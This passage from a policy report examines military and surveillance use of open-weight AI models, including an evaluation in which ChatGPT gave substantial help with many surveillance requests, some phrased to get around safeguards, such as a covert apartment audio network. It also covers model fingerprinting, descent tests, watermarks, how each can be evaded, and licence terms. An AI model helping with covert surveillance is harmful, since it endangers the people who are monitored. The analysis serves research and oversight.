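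OpenAI matched several of the user's other claims to public traces, including a rare hashtag and a website that published dissidents' personal details, but it could not confirm the claim about the models. "Experimented" could mean a working system or a single trial, and officials may exaggerate their modernisation in monthly reports. Still, the claim is better evidence than a press release because the user was not trying to impress OpenAI or the public.

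The same case shows how little a refusal can achieve. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead without its help. At the end of the month the user asked ChatGPT to polish a report on the campaign. The planners may have used a local model or written the plan themselves. The posts OpenAI found attracted almost no attention, but not because of the refusal.

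In June 2026 OpenAI described another group of users, whose vocabulary resembled that of people in China's public security system. They asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", keep logs, download videos for analysis and send risk alerts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) says ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not suggest how to collect it. OpenAI could not determine which institution the users belonged to, or why they were using an American model when the officials in the February case favoured local Chinese ones.

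All four reports have the same bias because OpenAI sees only people who use ChatGPT, which it does not offer in China. An agency that does everything on its own machines will never appear in them. OpenAI also competes with the Chinese developers whose models it names, and it uses these reports to argue for what it calls "democratic AI". The reports are good evidence that some surveillance developers choose open models, but they can't show how many do.

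### DeepSeek in Chinese police work

Chinese agencies have announced some of their uses of DeepSeek. Ryan and colleagues found that in February 2025 Hangzhou added DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain", a platform that combines data from across the city. Many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. One in Weiyuan County, Gansu, said its system could "analyse suspect trajectories and vehicle characteristics" using video feeds and sensors.

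Prisons are also using DeepSeek. In March 2025 Fujian's prison administration said it was using the model to build a "knowledge graph" of prisoners from their communications, family background and risk assessments, to predict trends and decide how to manage them. A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan claimed that its DeepSeek platform analysed inmates' psychological state and warned staff of abnormal emotions. If these systems work as described, prisoners could face consequences for their moods. But DeepSeek released R1 only in January 2025, so agencies that announced in February that they were using it had had little time to find out whether it worked.

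Cheung and Lau, who cover the police more briefly than the army, describe pilots in which DeepSeek combines case data, generates incident reports and advises officers on the ground. They say that most of these uses were still pilots in October 2025, and that the police mostly used DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks. This is plausible, and Ryan and colleagues also judge that generative AI is at an early stage in the city brains. However, Cheung and Lau's source for this claim is Minxin Pei's book *The Sentinel State*, which came out in 2024, before the police had started using DeepSeek.

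Cheung and Lau also write that police are using DeepSeek's "multimodal capabilities" to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds in real time. V3 and R1 accept only text, so either the police use one of the company's lesser-known image models, or separate software analyses the footage first and DeepSeek works on the results. In the second case, the surveillance still depends on older computer vision, and DeepSeek makes the results easier to search and summarise.

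Clerical uses matter because a model installed for paperwork could later be used for surveillance. A licence that forbids surveillance might well allow a police force to draft incident reports. Once the model is on the police network, officers could give it a list of petitioners to profile without downloading or buying anything new, and nobody outside the force would see the change.

AI also appeals to China's leaders as a way around a fragmented security bureaucracy that Xi Jinping has not managed to unify, according to the RAND study *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei and Rinaldi, 2026). Open-weight models suit this system because each county bureau can install its own copy without waiting for a national programme. Outsiders would then have to track hundreds of small installations.

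Open models don't meet every need. According to Ryan and colleagues, DeepSeek and most other commercial models don't handle languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan well enough to monitor what people say in them. Companies have little commercial reason to improve them, so the Chinese state is paying for models that can monitor these languages. Until the state's models are good enough, police lack a ready substitute in this area.

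Some police use AI on targets that most governments would consider legitimate. Zhang (2026) reported in *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web* that researchers linked to law enforcement had collected data from the dark web and built tools to classify illegal and sensitive material. Software that sorts criminal marketplaces by topic could also be used to sort political forums.

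### From open research to surveillance patents

Surveillance technology drew on open research long before developers published language model weights. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues measured this for computer vision in a 2025 study in *Nature*, which Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス:コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025) summarises. They examined more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, a leading conference in the field, and more than 23,000 patents that cited those papers.

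The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. Papers often obscured this by calling people "objects". The United States and China produced by far the most papers that led to surveillance patents.

The 90% includes papers on uses other than spying, such as pedestrian detection for driverless cars, which also extracts data about humans. The conference grew a great deal over the period, which would raise the number of papers of every kind. A patent may cite a paper without depending on it, and many patented inventions never reach a customer. CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature* notes that published research excludes classified projects and unpublished industry research, so the data also leave out some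 of the most relevant work.

Even so, the study is the best quantitative evidence that openly published vision research regularly ends up in surveillance technology, whether or not the researchers intend it. Open weights make this easier because a company that downloads them can start with a working model, while a company that has only a paper must still write the software, gather data and train a model.

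### Homeland Security's inventories

The United States is the best place to look for surveillance uses in a democracy because it publishes lists of its agencies' AI systems. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 86 law enforcement uses among the 238 in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inventory for 2025. DHS classified 35 of the 86 as "high impact", meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety.

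One entry, DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, describes a system that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used since May 2025 to process tips from the public. A language model writes a short English summary of each tip, whatever its original language, and recommends a category from a fixed list. Analysts can have it translate further details. ICE bought the system from Palantir, a large supplier of data software to governments. Another entry, DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, describes the use of generative AI to extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants to help officers build enforcement leads.

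Both show what language models add, since they turn messy text into information officers can act on. Mobile Fortify, an app in the same inventory, does an older kind of surveillance. FedScoop reports that it compares faces and fingerprints with government records to help agents check people's identity.

Neither language-model entry shows whether ICE uses open weights. The entry on tips mentions only "commercially available large language models" that their providers trained and ICE did not train further. These could be closed models or open ones that a vendor has put into a commercial product. FedAgent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects* describes an earlier pilot, announced in 2024, that would use "open-source technologies" to help investigators search and summarise their reports. But that phrase could refer to the surrounding software and not the model.

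The American records clearly identify the agency, purpose and vendor but not the model, while Chinese announcements often name the model and are vague about everything else. DHS could fix the gap in its records by adding one field to the form for the model's name.

The inventories also leave out classified tools, as New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* notes of the 2024 edition, which listed 198 uses. Agencies decide for themselves which of their systems are high impact. DHS decided that neither the tip system nor the address tool was, although it had initially presumed that the address tool was. Just Security has criticised DHS for treating human review of a tool's output as a reason to classify the tool as harmless to rights, because the output can still feed into an investigation and people tend to defer to machines.

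Agencies in democracies use language models for surveillance and immigration enforcement. Some of those models may well be open, but the public record contains no American evidence comparable to the line of code that named Llama.

### Surveillance requests that look like engineering

Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, tested how well training a hosted model to refuse requests can stop surveillance tools at the design stage. Hussain and Nicholas Vincent, both at Simon Fraser University, wrote 110 requests in seven categories, including the design of camera networks, the profiling of individuals and code for monitoring. Half were plain, and half used tricks to get around safeguards. The researchers submitted them to the free web version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026 and read every answer.

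ChatGPT generally handled surveillance requests as routine engineering tasks. It gave substantial help with 33 of the 55 plain requests. It answered six of the seven about infrastructure, including one for a system to run face recognition on 500 cameras at once, but helped with only four of the eleven about disinformation and censorship.

The researchers chose the requests and adjusted them after early trials, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps people who want to spy on others. One person judged the answers, using a yes or no that ignored severity. OpenAI didn't disclose which version of the model the researchers were using. The researchers also accept that much of the advice is probably available elsewhere in scattered form, and they didn't compare ChatGPT with a web search.

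The results include two different kinds of failure. In response to one plain request, ChatGPT supplied a detailed specification for a covert audio network in an apartment. The request included the word "covert", so better training could fix this failure. The request about 500 cameras is harder to handle because an airport might need the same system. Similarly, the same face recognition code may be used to unlock a phone, check a passport or track a dissident.

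Ambiguous requests would be hard to filter, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests for video-analysis code comes from someone building a tool of repression, and that a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests would be harmful, so a developer who refused them all would mostly be turning away ordinary engineers.

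Context helps identify surveillance work more than a stricter filter does. In the Peer Review case, code for processing social media posts could have belonged to a marketing firm. A sales pitch about protests and embassies, which came from a different account in the same group, made the code's purpose clear. OpenAI could connect the two because both had passed through its servers. If the developer had used the local Llama model to debug the code and write the pitch, neither OpenAI nor Meta would have had the code or the pitch to examine.

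## What can be observed after a model is released

The makers of surveillance tools won't always use ChatGPT, as they did in the Peer Review case, so outsiders have to look for other traces. Repositories and hosting companies keep records, examiners can sometimes recognise the model inside a product, and builders and buyers of military systems publish documents and occasionally lose equipment. Most of this evidence shows that a model is popular or that someone uses it, but very little shows what a particular unit is currently doing with it.

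### Downloads and registration forms

Download counts are easy to get but also easy to over-read, because they don't measure how many people use a model. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) credits Alibaba's Qwen family with over 700 million downloads. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that, according to the House committees' investigation, Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading repository. Developers are clearly interested in Chinese models, but these figures don't establish how many use them.

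Hugging Face generally counts a download when a computer requests a small companion file, such as the model's configuration file. A start-up whose software fetches a model every night therefore adds 365 downloads a year, while an army that fetches it once and copies it to 5,000 computers adds one. The repository's server logs can also show the internet address behind each request, but a military institute can download the model through a university's connection, a rented server or a mirror site.

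Registration forms can also record who obtained a model, if the user gives a real name. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examines how to enforce laws against AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, where investigators also want to know about private use of downloaded models. It notes that developers often ask for contact details and acceptance of a use policy before a download. A form can't constrain what the person does with the model, and it covers only one route to the weights. Meta asks people who want Llama from its Hugging Face page to fill in a form, but anyone can get Llama 3.1 without giving a name through Ollama, the program in the Peer Review case.

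### Declared and hidden base models

People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can state which model they started from, and counts of derivatives depend on these declarations. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* reports more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen on the site, more than for Meta's and Google's models combined. The declarations help people find public adaptations, and an uploader who fine-tunes a model on military manuals may well say so in the description. But Mai and colleagues warn that such signals are often self-reported, easy to falsify, and lost when a model moves to a file-sharing site, private forum or messaging channel.

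Some developers have commercial reasons to hide a model's origin. According to *FNF*, a 2026 paper on recognising copied models, some claim to have trained a model from scratch when they have copied someone else's weights and altered them slightly. Others don't mention the origin. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Outsiders could study Composer 2 because it was on sale, but they have no such access to an army's targeting software.

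Payment records don't help much either. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, although both used Chinese models. DoorDash was still able to tell the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. The committees learned this by asking, which wouldn't work with a foreign intelligence service.

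### What hosting companies could report

A company that runs models for others has better usage data than a repository, because every request passes through its machines. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many different models, publishes weekly usage rankings, and American Action Forum notes that five Chinese models were among the most used.

Such figures can quickly end up being repeated without their context. Fedasiuk writes that Chinese models went from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. These numbers closely resemble figures OpenRouter published for its own traffic, in which Chinese open models rose from about 1% to nearly 30% in their best weeks. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, and its data leave out the ChatGPT app and every private server, so the Chinese share of all AI use was probably much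 lower.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* proposes that hosts publish periodic reports on model adoption. Sites that offer models for download would report the number of downloads, and companies that run models for customers would report the number of queries or users. The proposal addresses a lack of disclosure about downstream impact. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, the average score for downstream impact was 15%, the lowest of any area.

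Quarterly usage totals would help economists more than arms controllers. They might show that use of a model is growing in some country or industry, but they wouldn't identify a police force using it or the force's purpose. The model's host may know both if it keeps logs and its contract allows it to read them. For example, it could see that an officer had pasted in a list of names. Anyone else would need a court order, a reporting requirement or a worried employee willing to disclose the information.

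### How one fingerprint works

Examiners with access to a suspect system can try to identify the model it uses. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) sorts fingerprinting methods by the access they need. Some compare the models' weights, some compare their internal activity as they run, and some compare only their answers. Comparing weights gives strong evidence, but it requires the weight files and can take a lot of computation for the largest models.

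*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares language models by their attention, which is how much each word draws on each earlier word as a model processes a text. Related models distribute attention in similar ways.

1. The examiner writes pairs of prompts that are almost identical but conflict in meaning. An invented example would be "The guard locked the gate, so nobody got in" and "The guard locked the gate, so everybody got in".
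2. The examiner runs both prompts through the suspect model and records the attention patterns.
3. Subtracting one pattern from the other removes most of what the prompts share and leaves the model's reaction to the conflict.
4. A mathematical summary reduces each of these differences to a short list of numbers.
5. The examiner repeats the process with the suspected parent and compares the two sets of lists.

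The comparison uses a measure called centred kernel alignment. With 60 pairs of prompts, for example, the examiner makes a 60-by-60 table for each model, showing how closely the model's reaction to each pair resembles its reaction to every other pair. The examiner then subtracts the averages, multiplies the two models' tables entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the overall size of the tables. The result is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. Because the measure compares patterns of resemblance, it works even if the two models' internal parts are in a different order.

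Across 60 pairs of models, Zhang and colleagues report scores above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated families. They tested derivatives made by fine-tuning a model, pruning it (removing parts) or merging it with others. The gap is so wide that the exact cutoff hardly matters. However, the main tests used Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion weights, and DeepSeek's V3 is nearly 50 times as large as the largest of these. Someone who knew about the test might also alter a model to avoid detection.

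### A statistical test of descent

Statistical tests of descent estimate how often chance alone would produce a match between two models. Even a high similarity score, such as 0.98, does not give that probability.

One approach exploits the arbitrary order of the neurons in a model. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and a programmer can shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. Each neuron's function depends on the random numbers used at the start of training. If two teams train models separately, neuron 17 in one is no more similar to neuron 17 in the other than to neuron 4,000. Fine-tuning, however, adjusts each neuron slightly but keeps it in the same position.

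The examiner first measures how similar the neurons in matching positions are across the two models. The next step is to shuffle the suspect's neurons at random and measure again, perhaps 999 times. If the models are unrelated, the real order is just one more random order, and it has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of scoring higher than all the shuffled ones. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are unrelated, is

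p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If none of the 999 shuffles matches the real order's score, p is 0.001. Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford published tests based on this principle in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). They ran the tests on all 210 pairs from a set of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, including pairs in which a model had undergone extensive further training.

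Anyone who knows about the simple version can defeat it by shuffling the neurons before handing over the model. Newer methods deal with this. MDIR first reconstructs which neurons correspond to which, then calculates a p-value for the match. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes MDIR as more reliable when someone has reordered the weights or trained the model much further. *FNF* uses patterns in which neurons activate together in response to the same input, which shuffling doesn't change.

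### Fine-tuning, merging and distillation

Fingerprints generally survive ordinary fine-tuning because it changes each weight only slightly. Low-rank adaptation, the technique behind ChatBIT, doesn't change the original weights at all. Merged models are harder to trace because they blend the weights of several models and may resemble each one less, though Zhang and colleagues found that their method still worked on them.

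Tests that compare weights cannot detect distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's outputs. The new model doesn't inherit the other's weights, so a test that finds no descent is correct. A PLA laboratory probably wanted the 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on the outputs of a larger DeepSeek model. Comparing weights should identify Llama, while comparing answers might well point to DeepSeek. Both results would be correct, so an investigator would have to decide whether to trace Meta's model or DeepSeek's.

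Tse and colleagues write that people can defeat methods for tracing a model's origin with some effort, but that these methods still make anonymous misuse harder and help to assign responsibility afterwards. That seems right for a commercial dispute, where a court might order a company to hand over its model. The methods are less promising for military uses, because nearly all of them require the suspect model's weights or answers, and investigators can't get either from a closed network. Even methods that don't require the weights can need more than the model's written answers. The copyright survey describes one that uses the scores a model gives to possible next words, which many finished products hide.

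*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that fingerprints a model from its stored weights alone, without running it. An investigator could use it on a captured hard drive, but would first have to obtain the drive.

### What a positive result means

To use invented numbers, suppose that a regulator could test every AI product on the market, and that 1 product in 200 derives from the model it is looking for. The test catches 90% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of all other products.

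Among 20,000 products, 100 would be derivatives, and the test would catch 90 of them. It would also flag 1% of the other 19,900, which is 199 products. Only 90 of the 289 positive results, or about 31%, would be correct. A regulator who treated every positive as proof would accuse the wrong company about two times in three. A negative result would be much more reliable, because only about 1 in 2,000 of the products that passed would be a derivative.

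Fingerprints are much better for checking a lead than for searching a whole market, because a positive result is more likely to be right when there is already a reason for suspicion. Suppose a tender accepts "DeepSeek or Qwen" and investigators think the supplier is equally likely to have chosen either. If they could run the same test for DeepSeek on the finished system, a positive result would be right about 99% of the time.

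The false-alarm rate matters more than the catch rate here, and it's hard to measure by trial. A test that raises no false alarms on 300 unrelated pairs of models could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1%. A valid p-value avoids this problem because the examiner can choose the false-alarm rate in advance. At one in a million, a search of 20,000 products would probably produce no false alarms. A match would rule out only coincidence, though. Two models can also match because both descend from a third, and the match by itself doesn't show which model came first.

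### Watermarks in the output

Even if nobody can examine the system, its output may turn up somewhere, and a watermark in it could identify the model. In one common scheme for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the software slightly favours one half. Unwatermarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 favoured words. If a text contains 140, somebody with the key can be almost certain that it is watermarked, because chance would produce at least that many less than once in ten million times. A 20-word post with 14 favoured words has the same proportion but is weaker evidence, because chance produces at least that many about 6% of the time.

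This scheme works well for a hosted model. With open weights, the user runs the software that picks the words and can use a version without the watermark. Developers can try to train the pattern into the weights, but Tse and colleagues warn that users can remove it by fine-tuning or editing the model. For images, Mai and colleagues find the research mixed on whether fine-tuning removes watermarks.

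Most military and surveillance output never reaches anyone who could check it for a watermark. An intelligence summary stays inside the agency, and an object detector produces only boxes and labels, which leave almost no room for a watermark. Propaganda is easier to check because its makers have to publish it, although social media posts are often too short for a reliable result. Police may also find watermarked material on a seized device. Mai and colleagues explain that the watermark could show which model made an image and help distinguish someone who created it from someone who only downloaded it.

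### Papers, leaks and captured equipment

Most of what outsiders know about military use comes from documents and accidents. Tenders, research papers and patents are indirect evidence because they come from the people around a system rather than from the system itself.

Leaks can be far more specific. In February 2024 someone posted internal files from I-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The files included staff chats, contracts and product manuals, and showed which police and intelligence bodies were customers. A similar leak from a company that installs open models could identify the model, the buyer and the purpose. But leaks are rare, investigators need time to authenticate them, and they show only what a company was doing before the leak.

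Captured weapons offer the best chance of examining a military model directly. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published the components of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for and select targets by itself. They included an Nvidia Jetson Orin computing module, but a parts list doesn't show which model the drone runs. To identify the model, engineers have to recover its weights from the drone's memory, which a careful manufacturer will have encrypted, and compare them with those of publicly available object-detection models.

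Some of the published fingerprinting methods wouldn't work here. The spectral method, for example, relies on a component of modern language models that small detectors generally lack. The shuffling test should work in principle, because detectors also have interchangeable parts. An examiner might then establish that the drone runs a version of YOLO. That finding would be reliable but not very useful, because anyone could have supplied the model.

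### Making sellers and users name the model

Governments can require companies to disclose which AI models their products contain, instead of trying to work it out themselves. In their November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China argue that models are much harder to trace than the Huawei network equipment that Congress later paid to remove, because a company can download a model once, rename it and pass it on inside other products. They propose an "AI bill of materials", which would help buyers identify the models behind a product and trace where they came from. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where a software bill of materials lists a program's components. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that the committees also want a standard for where models are sourced from. They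 would bar Chinese models from federal contract work, which officials could hardly enforce without knowing which models their contractors use.

*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Trump administration officials have discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim would be to discourage use of the models without formally restricting them. It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration.

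Both proposals aim to keep Chinese models out of American products, but they could also help track and restrict surveillance uses in countries where the police are subject to oversight. A city council, for example, could refuse to buy a monitoring tool without a bill of materials. If the seller also had to submit the weights, an inspector could use the fingerprint tests to check whether the tool contains the model the seller listed.

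PLA units that ask for DeepSeek by name already know which model they are getting. A bill of materials for such a system would go into the army's files, so it would not help outsiders.

### Knowing in time to act

Tse and colleagues call the monitoring of open-weight models after release "methodologically underdeveloped", and say that developers acknowledge this. The evidence on fingerprints and watermarks supports that judgement. However, one of the two organisations behind their framework is Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, which benefits if people believe that it can't monitor its users, because a PLA buyer asked for its GLM models in 2024.

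As indirect substitutes, the framework suggests that developers study the abuse of similar hosted models, monitor published derivatives, and share early warnings and incident reports. OpenAI's reports on Chinese surveillance work, an example of the first method, showed that some officials and contractors favour local models, and roughly for which tasks. As Tse and colleagues say, such methods can reveal kinds of misuse without closing the gap in visibility.

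A developer deciding whether to release its next model, or a government considering an export rule, can act on good reason to think that police forces will use such models to monitor dissidents, without knowing which forces. To stop a particular use, someone has to know who is using which model for what, while there is still time to intervene. The table compares how well each source meets that standard. "Direct" means that the evidence comes from the running system, its files or its output.

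| Evidence | Type | What it can show about a particular use | When it usually arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Indirect | Nothing | Before or during use |
| Registration forms | Indirect | Who obtained a copy, if they told the truth | Before use |
| Declared base models | Indirect | Sometimes a stated purpose | When someone publishes a derivative |
| Hosting logs | Direct | Customer, model and often the requests | During use |
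| Fingerprints and descent tests | Direct | The model; other evidence must supply the user and purpose | After someone gets access to the system |
| Output watermarks | Direct | The model behind a text or image | After the output circulates |
| Tenders | Indirect | A buyer's plan, sometimes with the model's name | Before use |
| Papers and patents | Indirect | An experiment or a design | Often months or years after the work |
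| Leaks | Indirect | Potentially everything | Unpredictable, usually late |
| Captured equipment | Direct | Potentially the model, user and purpose | After use in the field |

Of these sources, only hosting logs regularly give detailed evidence while a model is in use, and an army avoids them by running its own copy. Tenders are the best source of advance warning. Many of the PLA's AI tenders set deadlines of three to six months, so someone who read them on the day they appeared would have had about that long to respond. CSET's study of the tenders from 2023 and 2024 came out in 2026, after those deadlines had passed.

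## Licences that forbid military and surveillance use

A developer can attach a licence to its model without waiting for a government to act. The licence lets people copy and use the weights but can exclude stated purposes, such as warfare. However, it cannot physically prevent anyone from using the weights for those purposes. To stop an army that ignores a ban, the developer would have to learn of the breach and then convince a court that the army had a legal obligation to it.

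### What the clauses forbid

Developers who want to forbid certain uses often start from a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which resembles an open-source licence with a list of banned uses added. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compared 77 clauses from seven licences that contain such lists and sorted them into 22 types. Almost all the licences banned discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Only three had clauses on weapons: the terms for Meta's Llama 2, the ImpACT licences of the Allen Institute for AI, and the licence for a robotics platform called GRID.

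BigScience OpenRAIL, the licence for the multilingual language model BLOOM, has no military clause, but it does restrict using the model for law enforcement, the administration of justice, immigration or asylum. It gives the example of predicting that someone will commit a crime.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans activities that risk death or bodily harm, and its examples begin with "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* and its policy for Llama 3 have the same wording. The Llama 4 policy never uses the word "surveillance". Its closest clause bans collecting, processing or inferring private information about people without a legal right to do so.

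DeepSeek (2023) took most of its list of banned uses from the RAIL tradition. It left law enforcement off the list and added a ban on "military use in any way". It also banned spreading personal information without authorisation, and any use that harms people because of their social behaviour or predicted personality.

The usual permissive licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT, deliberately don't forbid any use. Chae and colleagues point out that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, doesn't approve licences that discriminate against a field of activity. A licence that excludes armies therefore can't be open source by that definition.

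The table shows how these terms apply to translating intercepted messages and searching lawful police evidence, two of the cases from the first section.

| Terms | An army unit translates intercepted messages | A detective searches a seized phone under a warrant |
|---|---|---|
| BigScience OpenRAIL | No specific ban | Arguably banned, as law enforcement |
| Llama 4 policy | Banned, as military use and espionage | Allowed, if the warrant covers the data |
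| DeepSeek licence of 2023 | Banned, as military use | Probably allowed, if authorised |
| Apache 2.0 and MIT | Allowed | Allowed |

Oddly, OpenRAIL may forbid the detective's use but not the army's. The Llama and DeepSeek licences handle these cases better, but small changes to the facts can make it unclear whether they apply. If a civilian intelligence agency translates the messages, Llama's ban on espionage still applies, but DeepSeek's ban on military use may not. DeepSeek's clause plainly covers an army payroll, and Llama's might too, depending on whether Meta meant to ban all military work or only work that could hurt someone.

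Police monitoring of dissidents is the hardest case. A government that has passed a surveillance law can argue that its police have a legal right to the data, which is all that Llama's privacy clause requires. Llama's ban on harassment and DeepSeek's ban on harming people for their social behaviour seem to fit better. But the police would be the first to interpret those bans, and in practice probably no one else would review their interpretation.

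### Which developers have dropped their restrictions

Of six widely used families of open models, only Llama still has a ban on military use in its current licence.

| Model family | Current terms | Military ban in the licence | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta's own licence, with a use policy | Yes | Nothing for Llama 4, but Meta's newer open model has a permissive licence |
| Gemma | Apache 2.0 | No | Google dropped its prohibited-use terms in April 2026 |
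| Qwen | Mostly Apache 2.0, with a separate usage policy | No | Little |
| DeepSeek | MIT for R1 and later main models | No | DeepSeek dropped its military ban in 2025 |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI's own licence | No | Stricter commercial terms since July 2026 |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0, with a short usage policy | No | Nothing |

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* bound users of earlier Gemma models to a separate list of prohibited uses. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the move to Apache 2.0 as a way to spare developers from having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Meta followed in August, and its *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the page for a compressed version of its newer open model, lists the licence as Apache 2.0. The model takes in images as well as text, can carry out tasks by itself and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Its licence allows military use, which Meta's policy still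 forbids for the older Llama 4.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 under the licence that banned military use, and R1 a month later under the MIT licence, which has no such ban. The change came just as the Chinese army was becoming interested. Chae and colleagues still list the restrictive agreement for DeepSeek's main models, while ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License*, a machine-written summary of the company's terms, describes an unrestricted grant. Because these sources disagree, it is safest to check the licence file that comes with each model.

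Among the PLA units that issued tenders in early 2025, any that installed the original V3 was breaking DeepSeek's own licence unless DeepSeek had given it permission, while any that installed R1 was not. The laboratory that asked for "DeepSeek-70B" probably meant the version built on Llama. If so, Meta's ban on military use would have applied to a Chinese army project even though the model came from a Chinese developer, because Chae and colleagues note that DeepSeek's distilled models carry the terms of their base models as well as the MIT licence.

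The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* requires users to obey applicable law but has no clause on military use or surveillance. It is more restrictive than the licence for Kimi K2, which was the MIT licence with one extra clause about displaying the model's name in very large products (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Companies that sell access to Kimi K3 must now sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million over twelve months.

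The Kimi K3 licence also exempts purely internal use from its commercial terms. An army that runs the model on its own network therefore owes Moonshot AI almost nothing, while a large cloud company has to negotiate. This makes sense for a developer that wants to enforce its terms, because cloud companies advertise which models they sell and can afford to pay.

### How common the restrictions are

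RAIL licences spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues found them on 1% of licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% in January 2024. Image generators accounted for much of this growth, because thousands of people adapted Stable Diffusion, which had a RAIL licence. RAIL licences ranked lower by downloads, in fourth place behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

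The share with use restrictions has since fallen. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2025) examined 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. It put licences with use restrictions at 12.1% and open-source licences at 61.5%. If the percentages refer to licensed models, about 79,000 had use restrictions, nearly twice as many as in January 2024. Developers were still adopting such licences, but permissive ones were spreading faster.

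Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found permissive licences on 61.4% and use policies on only 21.2%. The count predates Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, so it doesn't reflect Google's and Meta's moves to Apache 2.0.

McDuff and colleagues ran a public website that generated RAIL licences from ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. People made just over 300 licences with it in 14 months, and they chose the clauses on warfare and on injury or death less often than most others. The researchers suspect that people find it hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm, but the Chinese army's requests for help with targeting and command suggest that it could.

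### Whether a developer could win in court

Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford make the fullest case against relying on these terms in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, a 2025 article in the *Indiana Law Journal*. They observe that AI companies suspend the accounts of people who break their terms, but that no company had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach. They think the companies have good reason not to sue.

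Copyright would be a developer's best means of enforcing such a licence, because a copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work without permission, including people who never agreed to the licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court accepted that the author of free software for model railways could bring a copyright claim against someone who had ignored the licence's conditions. Open-source licences have relied on this principle since.

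US copyright, however, requires a human author. People write the training code and choose the data, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Henderson and Lemley conclude that copyright largely doesn't protect the weights. Chae and colleagues also think protection is unlikely, although they find no settled precedent.

Training a model differs from compiling software, because a compiler translates a program that a person wrote, and nobody writes a first version of the weights for the training process to translate. This difference weakens the argument a developer could make that copyright should protect weights because it protects compiled software, which a machine also produces. The law may differ in other countries. British law, for example, has protected some computer-generated works without a human author since 1988.

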